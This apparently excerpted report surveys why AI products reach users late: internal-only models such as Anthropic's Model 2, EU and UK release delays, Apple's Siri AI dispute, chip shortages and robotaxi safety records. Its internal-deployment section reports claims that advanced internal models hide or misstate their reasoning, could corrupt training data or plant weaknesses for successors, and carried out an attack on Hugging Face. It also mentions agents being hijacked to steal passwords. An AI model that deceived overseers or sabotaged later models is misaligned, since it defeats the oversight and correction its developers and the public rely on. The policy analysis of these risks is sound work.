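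Outsiders cannot easily check how much faster research has become. Anthropic's February risk report called the risk from automated research very low. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, though more evidence had appeared since. METR also recommended larger and more detailed surveys of how staff use the models. When Anthropic later released Fable 5.1, it judged that the model sped up internal research in line with current trends and remained well below its human researchers.

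An internal model can also produce training data for later models. Customers may then get some of Model 2's ability without using Model 2, but they get it later, and Anthropic decides which abilities to pass on.

If a company uses a model only internally, rivals cannot copy it by training on its answers, but they could still steal it. Mowshowitz thinks a theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, and criticises Anthropic because its security measures do not aim to stop nation states.

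Keeping a model internal saves computing power because a company has far fewer employees than customers, though each answer takes about as much computing power to produce for either. The saving matters because companies are often short of chips that their researchers could use. The company also avoids the work of a public launch, which Patel says includes classifiers, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, legal work, and extra training in skills, such as designing slides, that a model does not need in order to help with AI research.

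A company still has to pay for all this research, and if its best public model fell far behind a rival's, many customers would leave. Competition therefore lets a company hold back only its lead over its rivals' best public models. This limit weakens if all the leading companies hold back their best models, because no public release then forces the others to respond. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) warned that AI companies might increasingly reduce outside access for competitive gain.

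### How far ahead internal models are

The evidence from other companies is recent but imprecise. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March 2026. So outsiders can examine such models when companies agree. During those weeks, Anthropic's staff were already using an early version of Mythos Preview, which the public did not hear about until April.

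By November, the gap between unreleased and public models appeared larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

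The employees were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. Their claim is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in August that Model 2 was only slightly better than Mythos 5. The gap may have grown in three months, or the employees may have been describing different models.

Public results make it plausible that companies' unreleased models are substantially better than the ones they sell. In November an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. But a company can give a research model far more computing time than a customer would pay for, and an expert can guide it, so these results do not show how much better the models are at ordinary work.

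There is therefore strong evidence of a gap at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of its size. There is much less evidence about Google and Meta, and METR's exercise ended in March.

### What outsiders can see and stop

The usual limits on a release date have little effect on internal use. Customers cannot demand a model they have never heard of, and rivals cannot respond to it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators also learn much less about internal models, because outside use produces public signs. It traces the gaps in current rules to product regulation, which assumes that companies finish developing a product before they use it, that the risks come from customers, and that legal duties should begin when a product enters the market. Model 2 fits none of these assumptions, since Anthropic was using it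 to develop other models.

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 under its voluntary policy. The policy requires a risk report every three to six months, covering internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those already analysed. These include any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic decides between reports that an internal model could pose these greater risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

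The 30 days start when the company makes that decision, however long its staff have already been using the model. The chief executive and another company official have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate. An outside review is required only if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can also ask for a review at any time, but it did not ask for one in August.

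California has made part of this compulsory. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally".

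Such a developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. The law requires a public report on a particular model only when the developer makes that model available to others, so Anthropic could have complied without telling the public that Model 2 existed.

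SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state and protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But no official can forbid internal use, and the law does not limit how long a company may keep a model to itself.

The federal government may have more power than California over models used only inside a company. Its June order on Mythos 5 covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it applied to internal use as well as sales. The legal case for restricting internal use could be stronger than the case for restricting sales, because a foreign engineer, unlike a customer, may handle the model's weights or code. However, officials would have to know about a model before they could issue such an order.

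### Does the EU's research exemption apply?

The EU's AI Act is harder to interpret. It exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

A company could argue that a model like Model 2 is permanently exempt because it never goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are marketed. Under the Act's introductory text, which guides interpretation, the duties on models should not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An American company that uses its internal model only in the United States may also fall outside the duties, because they apply to companies that market models in the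 EU.

The opposing argument is based on Anthropic's heavy internal use of Model 2 for coding and generating data. If that work went into products that Anthropic sells in Europe, research was not the model's sole purpose, and its use may have been essential to a service for others. Under the same introductory text, models posing systemic risk should "always be subject" to the relevant duties. Those duties include assessing risks from a model's development as well as from its sale.

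The European Commission's 2025 guidelines offer some support for this second argument. Under the guidelines, a model's life starts with its main pretraining run, and the developer's later work on it counts as part of the same model. If Model 2 came from the same run as a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that the existing duties cover it too. Anthropic has not published enough about Model 2's training to settle this.

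The exemption probably covers a model that a company trains separately, uses only for research and never sells. The case for exempting a variant of a commercial model is much weaker if the variant helps to build the company's products. Even where the duties apply, the Commission cannot easily enforce them on a model it doesn't know about.

### Ordinary testing, or the most important kind of control?

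Internal use can be viewed favourably as a normal part of development. Companies make many prototypes, and the public would gain little from being able to buy them all. A few thousand employees are easier to vet than millions of customers, and faults they find early never reach customers. Model 1 fits this description, and so does staff's use of Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement. Judging by the published figures, customers also lost little by not having Model 2 in August.

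A model can be dangerous without being on sale. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Patel argues that a model too untrustworthy for the public is certainly too untrustworthy to build its successor, because it could corrupt training data or leave hidden weaknesses for later models to exploit. In Patel's view, a company that keeps a model internal still has to solve every problem of public release before it can trust the model with this work.

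Whether internal use is safer than public release depends on why the company is holding the model back. If the concern is that strangers will trick the model into helping with a weapon, restricting access to vetted staff reduces the danger. But vetting staff does nothing about a model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions, and such a model can do more damage where it has access to the company's code and training systems. Some of Mills's sources described this more worrying case, in which the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or give false accounts of it.

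The other concern is power. If AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best internal model can improve it fastest, and outsiders may not learn how far ahead it is. Some people told Mills that companies could keep frontier models to themselves and offer outsiders products based on them, in areas such as science and business. The public would then share some of the benefits, but the companies would choose which problems the models worked on.

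Patel proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had the model for at least 90 days. This would amend Amodei's proposal for a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, a longer version of Anthropic's own 14-day wait. The public version could have safeguards and refuse to help with AI research. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview for AI research until 7 September at the earliest, 90 days after Fable 5 went on sale and more than six months after staff first had the model. It could not have used Model 2 for this research without releasing it.

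The rule would remove much of the reward for secrecy, but it would also make a company's research depend on releasing its best model quickly. A company that needed another two months to finish its safeguards would have a strong reason to release the model before they were ready. A government could reduce that pressure by requiring a company to have its safeguards approved before release, or it could send evaluators to inspect internal models without requiring their release, as the SAFE AI Act does. Inspection would reduce the secrecy around a model like Model 2, but the company would still be its only user.

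## Europe: what 375 model releases show about regulation

European law can delay the release of models that companies sell, though it may not cover a model that its developer never sells. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, measured how often such delays happened across 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The study counted a release as affected if it reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or never did, and used public sources to assess the most likely reason.

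### How often Europeans had to wait

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay in getting the top-ranked model | 71 days, web app only | none |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | none | none |

About nine releases in ten therefore reached the EU at the same time as the United States. The companies delayed or withheld roughly 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK, or about five a year in the EU and three in the UK. Meta raises the average considerably. The other three companies, weighted equally, delayed or withheld an average of only about 6% of their releases in the EU.

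The 11% is hard to interpret by itself because it combines late models with models that never arrived, and counts a minor model the same as a company's best one. The figures for the top-ranked model, based on Epoch AI's index of general ability, better show what users lost. The UK never waited for the top-ranked model. The EU waited once, in spring 2024, when Anthropic took 71 days to bring the Claude 3 Opus web app there. Software developers in the EU could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day, so Europeans who couldn't sign up for it directly might still have used it inside another company's product. The 71 days were about 2% of the eight years GovAI studied.

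Europeans have waited longer for some products built on these models. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, arrived nine months late and in only eight member states. A count of model releases probably misses many such delays.

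The comparison with the United States also misses delays that affect everyone. If a company finishes its European legal work before launching anywhere, Americans wait too, and the study records no delay. This probably did not happen often with the best models, because a company in a close race would not want to delay its American launch for long.

Delays became less common. GovAI suggests this was because the companies grew from research organisations into commercial ones, with established legal teams and more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators made the rules clearer. By early 2026, most of the models Europeans could not get were also available to few Americans. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber, for example, went only to selected organisations. GovAI concludes that US national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does. The June suspension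 of Claude Fable 5, which cut off Europeans for nineteen days, supports that view.

### Why data protection delayed releases

GovAI's researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release. That is close to the sum of the EU and UK figures, so a model that was late in both places probably counts twice. They tentatively attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, including too little computing power, missing language support and products that were not ready. The published breakdown gives no cause for the remaining three, so on this count regulation was the main cause in 82% to 87% of cases.

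Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using information about identifiable people. Developers train language models on very large amounts of web text, much of it about people who never agreed to this. For several years it was unclear how regulators would apply the law to such training. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text models, perhaps because faces and voices identify people more directly.

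Google's chatbot Bard shows how this can delay a launch. In 2023 Google had released Bard in more than 160 countries, including Britain, and was about to bring it to the EU. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, was still waiting for details of how Bard complied with the law. The commission's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said that "Bard will not now launch this week", according to CoinGeek. Google opened Bard to EU users that July, nearly four months after Americans and Britons could first join the waiting list. This case is unusually convincing because the regulator itself explained the delay.

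Britain kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, so the text of the law cannot explain why Bard launched in Britain first. GovAI attributes the overall gap between the EU and the UK to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. The gap is about 15 releases over eight years, and enforcement may not account for all of them. The EU has 24 official languages, for example, so a company whose model worked well only in English had less reason to release it there quickly.

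Meta's high rate may have a similar explanation. It owns Facebook and Instagram, whose posts are useful training data but contain a lot of personal information. It also publishes the weights of many of its models, and it cannot recall copies of them if a regulator later objects to the training data. TechRepublic reported that in April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe. Europeans could still find copies of the weights online, but a business would have been unwise to build a product on a model it had no licence to use.

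Companies had good reason to take the regulators seriously. Several EU countries banned the Chinese app DeepSeek over its use of personal data, according to Euronews (2025), and the Irish regulator took the social media platform X to court over its chatbot, Grok. Neither DeepSeek nor the maker of Grok is in GovAI's dataset.

The study counts late model releases but does not estimate the value of the privacy that Europeans gained from the same rules. It also does not measure how much people use AI, so Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, goes further than the evidence when she writes that the rules are "stalling AI adoption". John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, told her more modestly that policymakers should consider delays when they design and apply AI rules.

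If unclear rules caused part of the delay, regulators can shorten it by clarifying them, without weakening anyone's privacy. Euroconsumers, a consumer group, asked authorities for clear guidance so that the legal framework would not keep AI products from European consumers. By July 2026 the European Parliament was also considering changes to the rules themselves in the Digital Omnibus, a package intended partly to make data rules more workable for AI developers.

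### When a company blames a rule

A company that blames a law for a delay may also be trying to change the law. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that many European policymakers believed American companies were slowing their European launches to make a political point. The companies said they were only being prudent.

GovAI's researchers worked from public sources, and for many delays the main public source is likely to be the company's own explanation. They would have to be wrong about 22 of the 56 regulatory cases for regulation's share of the 68 to fall to half. That is a comfortable margin if the mistakes are random, but less so if companies routinely exaggerate the effect of regulation, because the mistakes would then all inflate regulation's share.

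The fall in delays is some evidence against the policymakers' suspicion. The four companies delayed no public releases in the first five months of 2026, before the Digital Omnibus passed. A company that withheld models only to put pressure on lawmakers would have had little reason to stop before the law changed. The fall fits better with lawyers gradually learning what regulators would accept, although competition for European customers could also have ended a political protest.

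A better test is whether the company could have released the product on other terms. This test can be applied to Apple's dispute with the European Commission over its voice assistant, because both sides described the terms publicly.

### Apple, the Commission and Siri AI

On 8 June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant that runs on Google's Gemini models. The same day, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get it with that year's software. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest technology platforms, known as gatekeepers, to give rivals' products access to the same features as their own.

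According to Apple, the Commission's reading of the law would force it to let any company's assistant read and send messages, make purchases, open files and control other apps, without adequate protection for users. Apple had designed an intermediary, Trusted System Agent, to let other assistants use the same features safely. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU immediately and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

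The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA prevents the company from introducing new products. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports him as saying that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. Another Commission statement, quoted in Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* (2026), said Apple "did not develop proposals for DMA compliant interoperability solutions".

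These accounts differ more in how they describe the facts than in the facts themselves. The law allowed Apple to launch Siri AI only if it opened the iPhone to rival assistants at the same time. Europeans would have had Siri AI at launch if either the Commission had accepted the 18-month plan or Apple had been willing and able to give rivals equal access from the first day. Both the rule and Apple's choice therefore delayed the release. Only Apple knows whether it could have built safe access in time.

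Some people suspected that the product itself was the problem. *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), from the German technology blog mobiFlip, argued that Apple had probably not finished Siri AI, that the test version still lacked many languages, and that Apple could have offered a reduced version in the EU. It predicted a European launch in spring 2027, along with German-language support.

Apple's choice of devices is evidence against this explanation. It offered Siri AI to EU users on Mac computers and its Vision headset. It withheld the assistant on iPhones and iPads, whose operating systems the DMA covers, and on the Apple Watch, where Siri AI needs a paired iPhone. Unfinished software, a shortage of languages or the GDPR would have affected European Mac owners too, so the DMA did affect Apple's decision. But a company bargaining over the DMA would also have withheld the product on the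 devices the DMA covers, so the choice of devices cannot show whether Apple was unable or unwilling to comply.

Apple had delayed AI features in the EU once before, as The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* notes. In 2024 it kept its first set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, off European iPhones because of uncertainty about the DMA. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called this a "stunning" declaration that Apple was disabling competition, according to PocketGamer.biz's *EU*. The features reached the EU in spring 2025 although the Act was still in force, which suggests that the obstacle was uncertainty or negotiation rather than an outright prohibition. Apple (2025) later listed other features it had held back in the EU, including two in its Maps app that store a user's locations on the phone. Those features would have raised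 the same question of sharing with rivals, so the dispute is more about access to the iPhone than about AI.

Apple had a commercial interest in the delay as well as a security argument for it. An assistant that can act inside every app is more valuable if no competitor can do the same, and Apple's plan would have given Siri AI that advantage for up to 18 months. The security argument may still be right. Researchers have shown that attackers can hijack AI agents to steal passwords and personal files, and a phone holds plenty of both. But outsiders can't tell whether protecting users or protecting its own position mattered more to Apple.

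The argument has since become friendlier. On 1 July, Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* reported that a Commission spokesperson had used that word for a call between Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. By November, mobiFlip thought a settlement over alternative app stores had helped. If so, Siri AI was one item in a larger negotiation. On 8 December, Cook's successor, John Ternus, said Apple wanted to make Siri AI available to everyone while preserving privacy and security. EU users still had it only on Macs, according to trend.at's *KI-Siri* (2026).

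### What changed on 2 August 2026

The GDPR and the DMA were already in force when the EU's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025. The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for these models during the first year. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed or prevented any release up to May 2026, but its data cover only ten months of the rules and no enforcement.

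Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and require the company to reduce risks. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The powers cover every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

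The AI Act does not require a company to get approval before it releases a model, though the Commission can act against a model already on the market. The Act would therefore delay releases mainly by making companies afraid to launch before they were sure of complying. That effect could be strong, since the GDPR does not generally require advance approval either, and it seems to have caused most of the delays in GovAI's data.

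The European Commission has tried to reassure companies with published guidance, which states that "in one important way, nothing changes in August" and that the AI Office prefers to settle questions through "technical compliance dialogues". Formal measures are for cases these talks don't resolve. Even then, a company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding instead of ordering measures itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this with EU competition law, where companies often promise to change their behaviour to end an investigation. A company in such talks might agree to postpone a European launch, and the public would not necessarily learn why.

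The AI Office also has limited staff. Fortune (2026) reported just before the powers took effect that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but some summaries were still missing on the first day of enforcement. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that the published ones often left out basic information, such as which websites the developers had copied. If companies were selling models without these summaries, the requirement had not delayed their release.

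Amendments to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). From 2 December 2026, the same amendments also ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

No company appears to have publicly blamed the AI Act for keeping a frontier model out of Europe since August. Apple's dispute is about the DMA. But four months is a short time, and companies do not have to explain why a product is late. The clearest sign that the Act had delayed a release would be a model that launched on the same day in the United States and Britain, which has no equivalent law, but later in the EU, while the AI Office had unanswered questions about it on record. The Irish regulator had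 such questions on record about Bard.

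## Releases held up by the technology: computing capacity and driverless cars

A company may want to release a product and have every permission it needs, but still be unable to. AI companies have launched models without enough chips to serve all their customers. Driverless cars reached the public years later than their makers promised, and still serve only some cities.

### Why a finished model can wait for chips

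A model does a calculation for every piece of text it produces, so the number of chips a company needs depends on how many people use the model at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that eight chips can hold one copy of a model and answer 100 people at once. A company with 1,000 testers, 50 of them active at any time, needs eight chips. If it opens the model to 20 million subscribers and 2% of them use it at the busiest moment, it must answer 400,000 people at once, which takes 32,000 chips. Customers also expect an answer in seconds, so their requests can't be left to run overnight as testers' work can.

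A shortage of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, delayed part of OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. Reuters' *OpenAI introduces GPT-4.5, promises broader access soon* (2025) reported that the model went first to developers and to subscribers on the $200-a-month Pro plan. According to Quartz, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had wanted to include the cheaper Plus plan on the same day but was "out of GPUs". The company expected to add tens of thousands of them the following week and then open the model to Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman*. HiDubai Focus' *OpenAI to Roll Out GPT-4.5 to ChatGPT Plus Users in Phases* reported that OpenAI let these subscribers in over several days because, Altman said, admitting everyone at once would have meant "a very low rate limit".

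Developers could use GPT-4.5 immediately, but at a price that discouraged heavy use. ITdaily's *OpenAI faces GPU shortage at launch GPT-4.5* lists the price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. The input price was three times what Anthropic later charged for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI rationed GPT-4.5 by price, plan and usage limits, while Anthropic chose which customers could use its model.

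According to Altman, a shortage of computing capacity held up the release to Plus subscribers, but only for about a week. It did not delay the first release. The shortage also partly reflected OpenAI's priorities. The company could have taken chips from its older models or its research, but it chose not to make existing customers wait for the sake of new ones.

### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips. The world's total stock of AI computing power had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million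 H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

Newer chips also run models more efficiently than their raw speed suggests. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At the faster rate, the world would need about 18 months to build enough capacity for a model that took ten times as much computing per answer, if the number of users stayed the same. Engineers can shorten this wait by reducing the computing the model needs, as OpenAI's engineers did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

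Demand can absorb new chips quickly. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured how much OpenAI's own researchers use AI agents, valued at the prices customers pay. A year of monthly doubling would multiply that use about 4,000 times, so the trend cannot last long, but while it does, staff compete with customers for the same machines. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, point out that manufacturers cannot make enough chips to satisfy both because high-bandwidth memory is in limited supply. Li and Bye still expect the chips made over the next two years to be able to run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models.

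The clearest cases of delay in late 2026 are Chinese. By Epoch AI's count, about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. The US government has also restricted access to some advanced computing outside China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reported in November that these restrictions could delay Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, from that month into 2027. They could also lengthen the gap between releases from Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, from six months to twelve or more. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, up from the four to seven months researchers had measured earlier.

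These are forecasts, and Chinese developers have beaten expectations before. If the forecasts prove right, the delays will count as caused by a government, because the chips exist and the developers would buy them. The shortage probably affects training models more than running them, because both companies publish their models' weights and other firms can supply the chips to run them.

### The dates that driverless cars missed

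A shortage of chips delayed GPT-4.5 for some customers by days. Makers of driverless cars have missed their dates by years.

| Who made the promise | What they promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would use self-driving cars within five years | The project, now called Waymo, opened rides without a human driver to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
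| General Motors, 2017 | Its subsidiary Cruise would run a commercial service in 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020 | Tesla started with 10 to 12 cars in June 2025, each with an employee aboard |

The state of the technology, which Musk had judged far too optimistically, best explains Tesla's delay. Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017, so Tesla could legally have started in Austin years earlier if its cars had been able to drive themselves. Competition from rivals would have brought the launch forward.

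Later forecasts were also too optimistic, though less so. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* suggested that they could reach a million by early 2026 if this growth continued. Fortune (2026) reported that the figure was just over 400,000 in February 2026.

### Waymo's expansion, city by city

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and operated in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). More than half of the cars are in California. Bloomberg estimates that over 1,200 are in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles, but only about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

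Waymo releases its service in stages, much as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but by adding places instead of releasing larger models. At the start of September, it began gradually admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where tens of thousands of people had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

The permits a driverless car company needs depend on the state. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company's cars may drive without a human, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. In mid-August the commission approved a Waymo service area covering 18 counties, including San Diego, where rides began about two weeks later. Waymo may have planned the San Diego launch for September regardless of when the approval came, since it opened in Tampa at the same time and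 Florida has far fewer restrictions.

A company may receive a permit before it is ready to use it. Waymo said it would expand gradually across the 18 counties. It had recently had to stop driving on freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Hubbard (2026) calculates in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's rides in California averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% fewer than in June, before rising to 357,000 in September.

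Over the same summer, Waymo's cars drove 48% of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41% in the spring. A company short of cars would try hard to keep them full, so fleet size probably did not limit Waymo there, though some of the empty cars may have been preparing for new areas.

Waymo publishes the most detailed safety record in the industry. It compares the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same areas. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upwards.

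Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 95% lower, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and its methods have passed peer review. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities it covers get almost no snow. Analysts also note that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative wrote early in 2026 that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. He may still be right about minor crashes, because people report so few of their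 own. But Waymo's advantage on injuries would disappear only if the estimated human rate were more than five times too high.

### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides all over San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

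Three weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It judged the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting their safety. The department said Cruise had not at first shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. The company then stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

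The state ended Cruise's service in California, but General Motors itself chose to withdraw permanently, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition.

In April 2023, Cruise reported that its cars had 54% fewer collisions in their first million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in a comparable setting. But a million miles is too few to learn much about serious crashes. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in San Francisco have 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet of ordinary drivers would most likely have had none over that distance either.

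### Tesla's faster start

Tesla began removing safety monitors from some of its cars in Austin in January 2026, and by August the whole fleet there seemed to be running without them (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In early December the fleet had more than 1,300 cars, most of them in Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than other states do (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report in October (summarised in DoNews, 2026, *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告*). The weekly mileages below are from Lambert (2026), *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*.

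| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | About 4,000 (October 2026) | Over 1,300 (December 2026) |
| Driverless miles per week | 3.90 million (average, April to June) | 558,000 (best week, October) |
| Miles in the safety record | 271.3 million | 3.1 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0 |
| Human rate used for comparison | 3.77 | About 2.9 |

After Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin in one week, Musk said that the competition with Waymo there "was never a real contest". Lambert points out that Musk compared Tesla's latest week with Waymo's spring average, because Waymo publishes its figures about three months late. But Tesla is growing faster. In December it claimed 10 million autonomous miles in total, though it did not say whether this included miles with a monitor aboard.

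Tesla's report of no injuries in 3.1 million miles is encouraging, but the distance is short. Human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes over that distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have had only about one chance in 8,000 of having none. A fleet with Waymo's rate would have had about two, and one chance in eight of having none. Tesla's cars therefore seem better than the average human at avoiding injuries, but they have driven too few miles to tell whether they are as safe as Waymo's. The record is even less useful for judging serious injuries, because even human drivers would probably have had fewer than one such crash.

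Tesla's earlier record was worse. In February EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, most of them with a monitor in the car. It compared this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, which exaggerates the difference because robotaxi companies must report far smaller collisions. A fairer comparison is with Waymo, whose California count includes any contact, however slight. Waymo had 6.0 collisions per million miles last summer, while Tesla's early service had 17.5, about three times as many.

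Tesla's figures are also harder for outsiders to check. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that, as of February, Tesla was the only operator that removed the whole description of each crash from its federal filings, calling it confidential business information. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026) used November's federal data to argue that the robotaxis' crashes were rising faster than their mileage, and found five interventions by remote operators.

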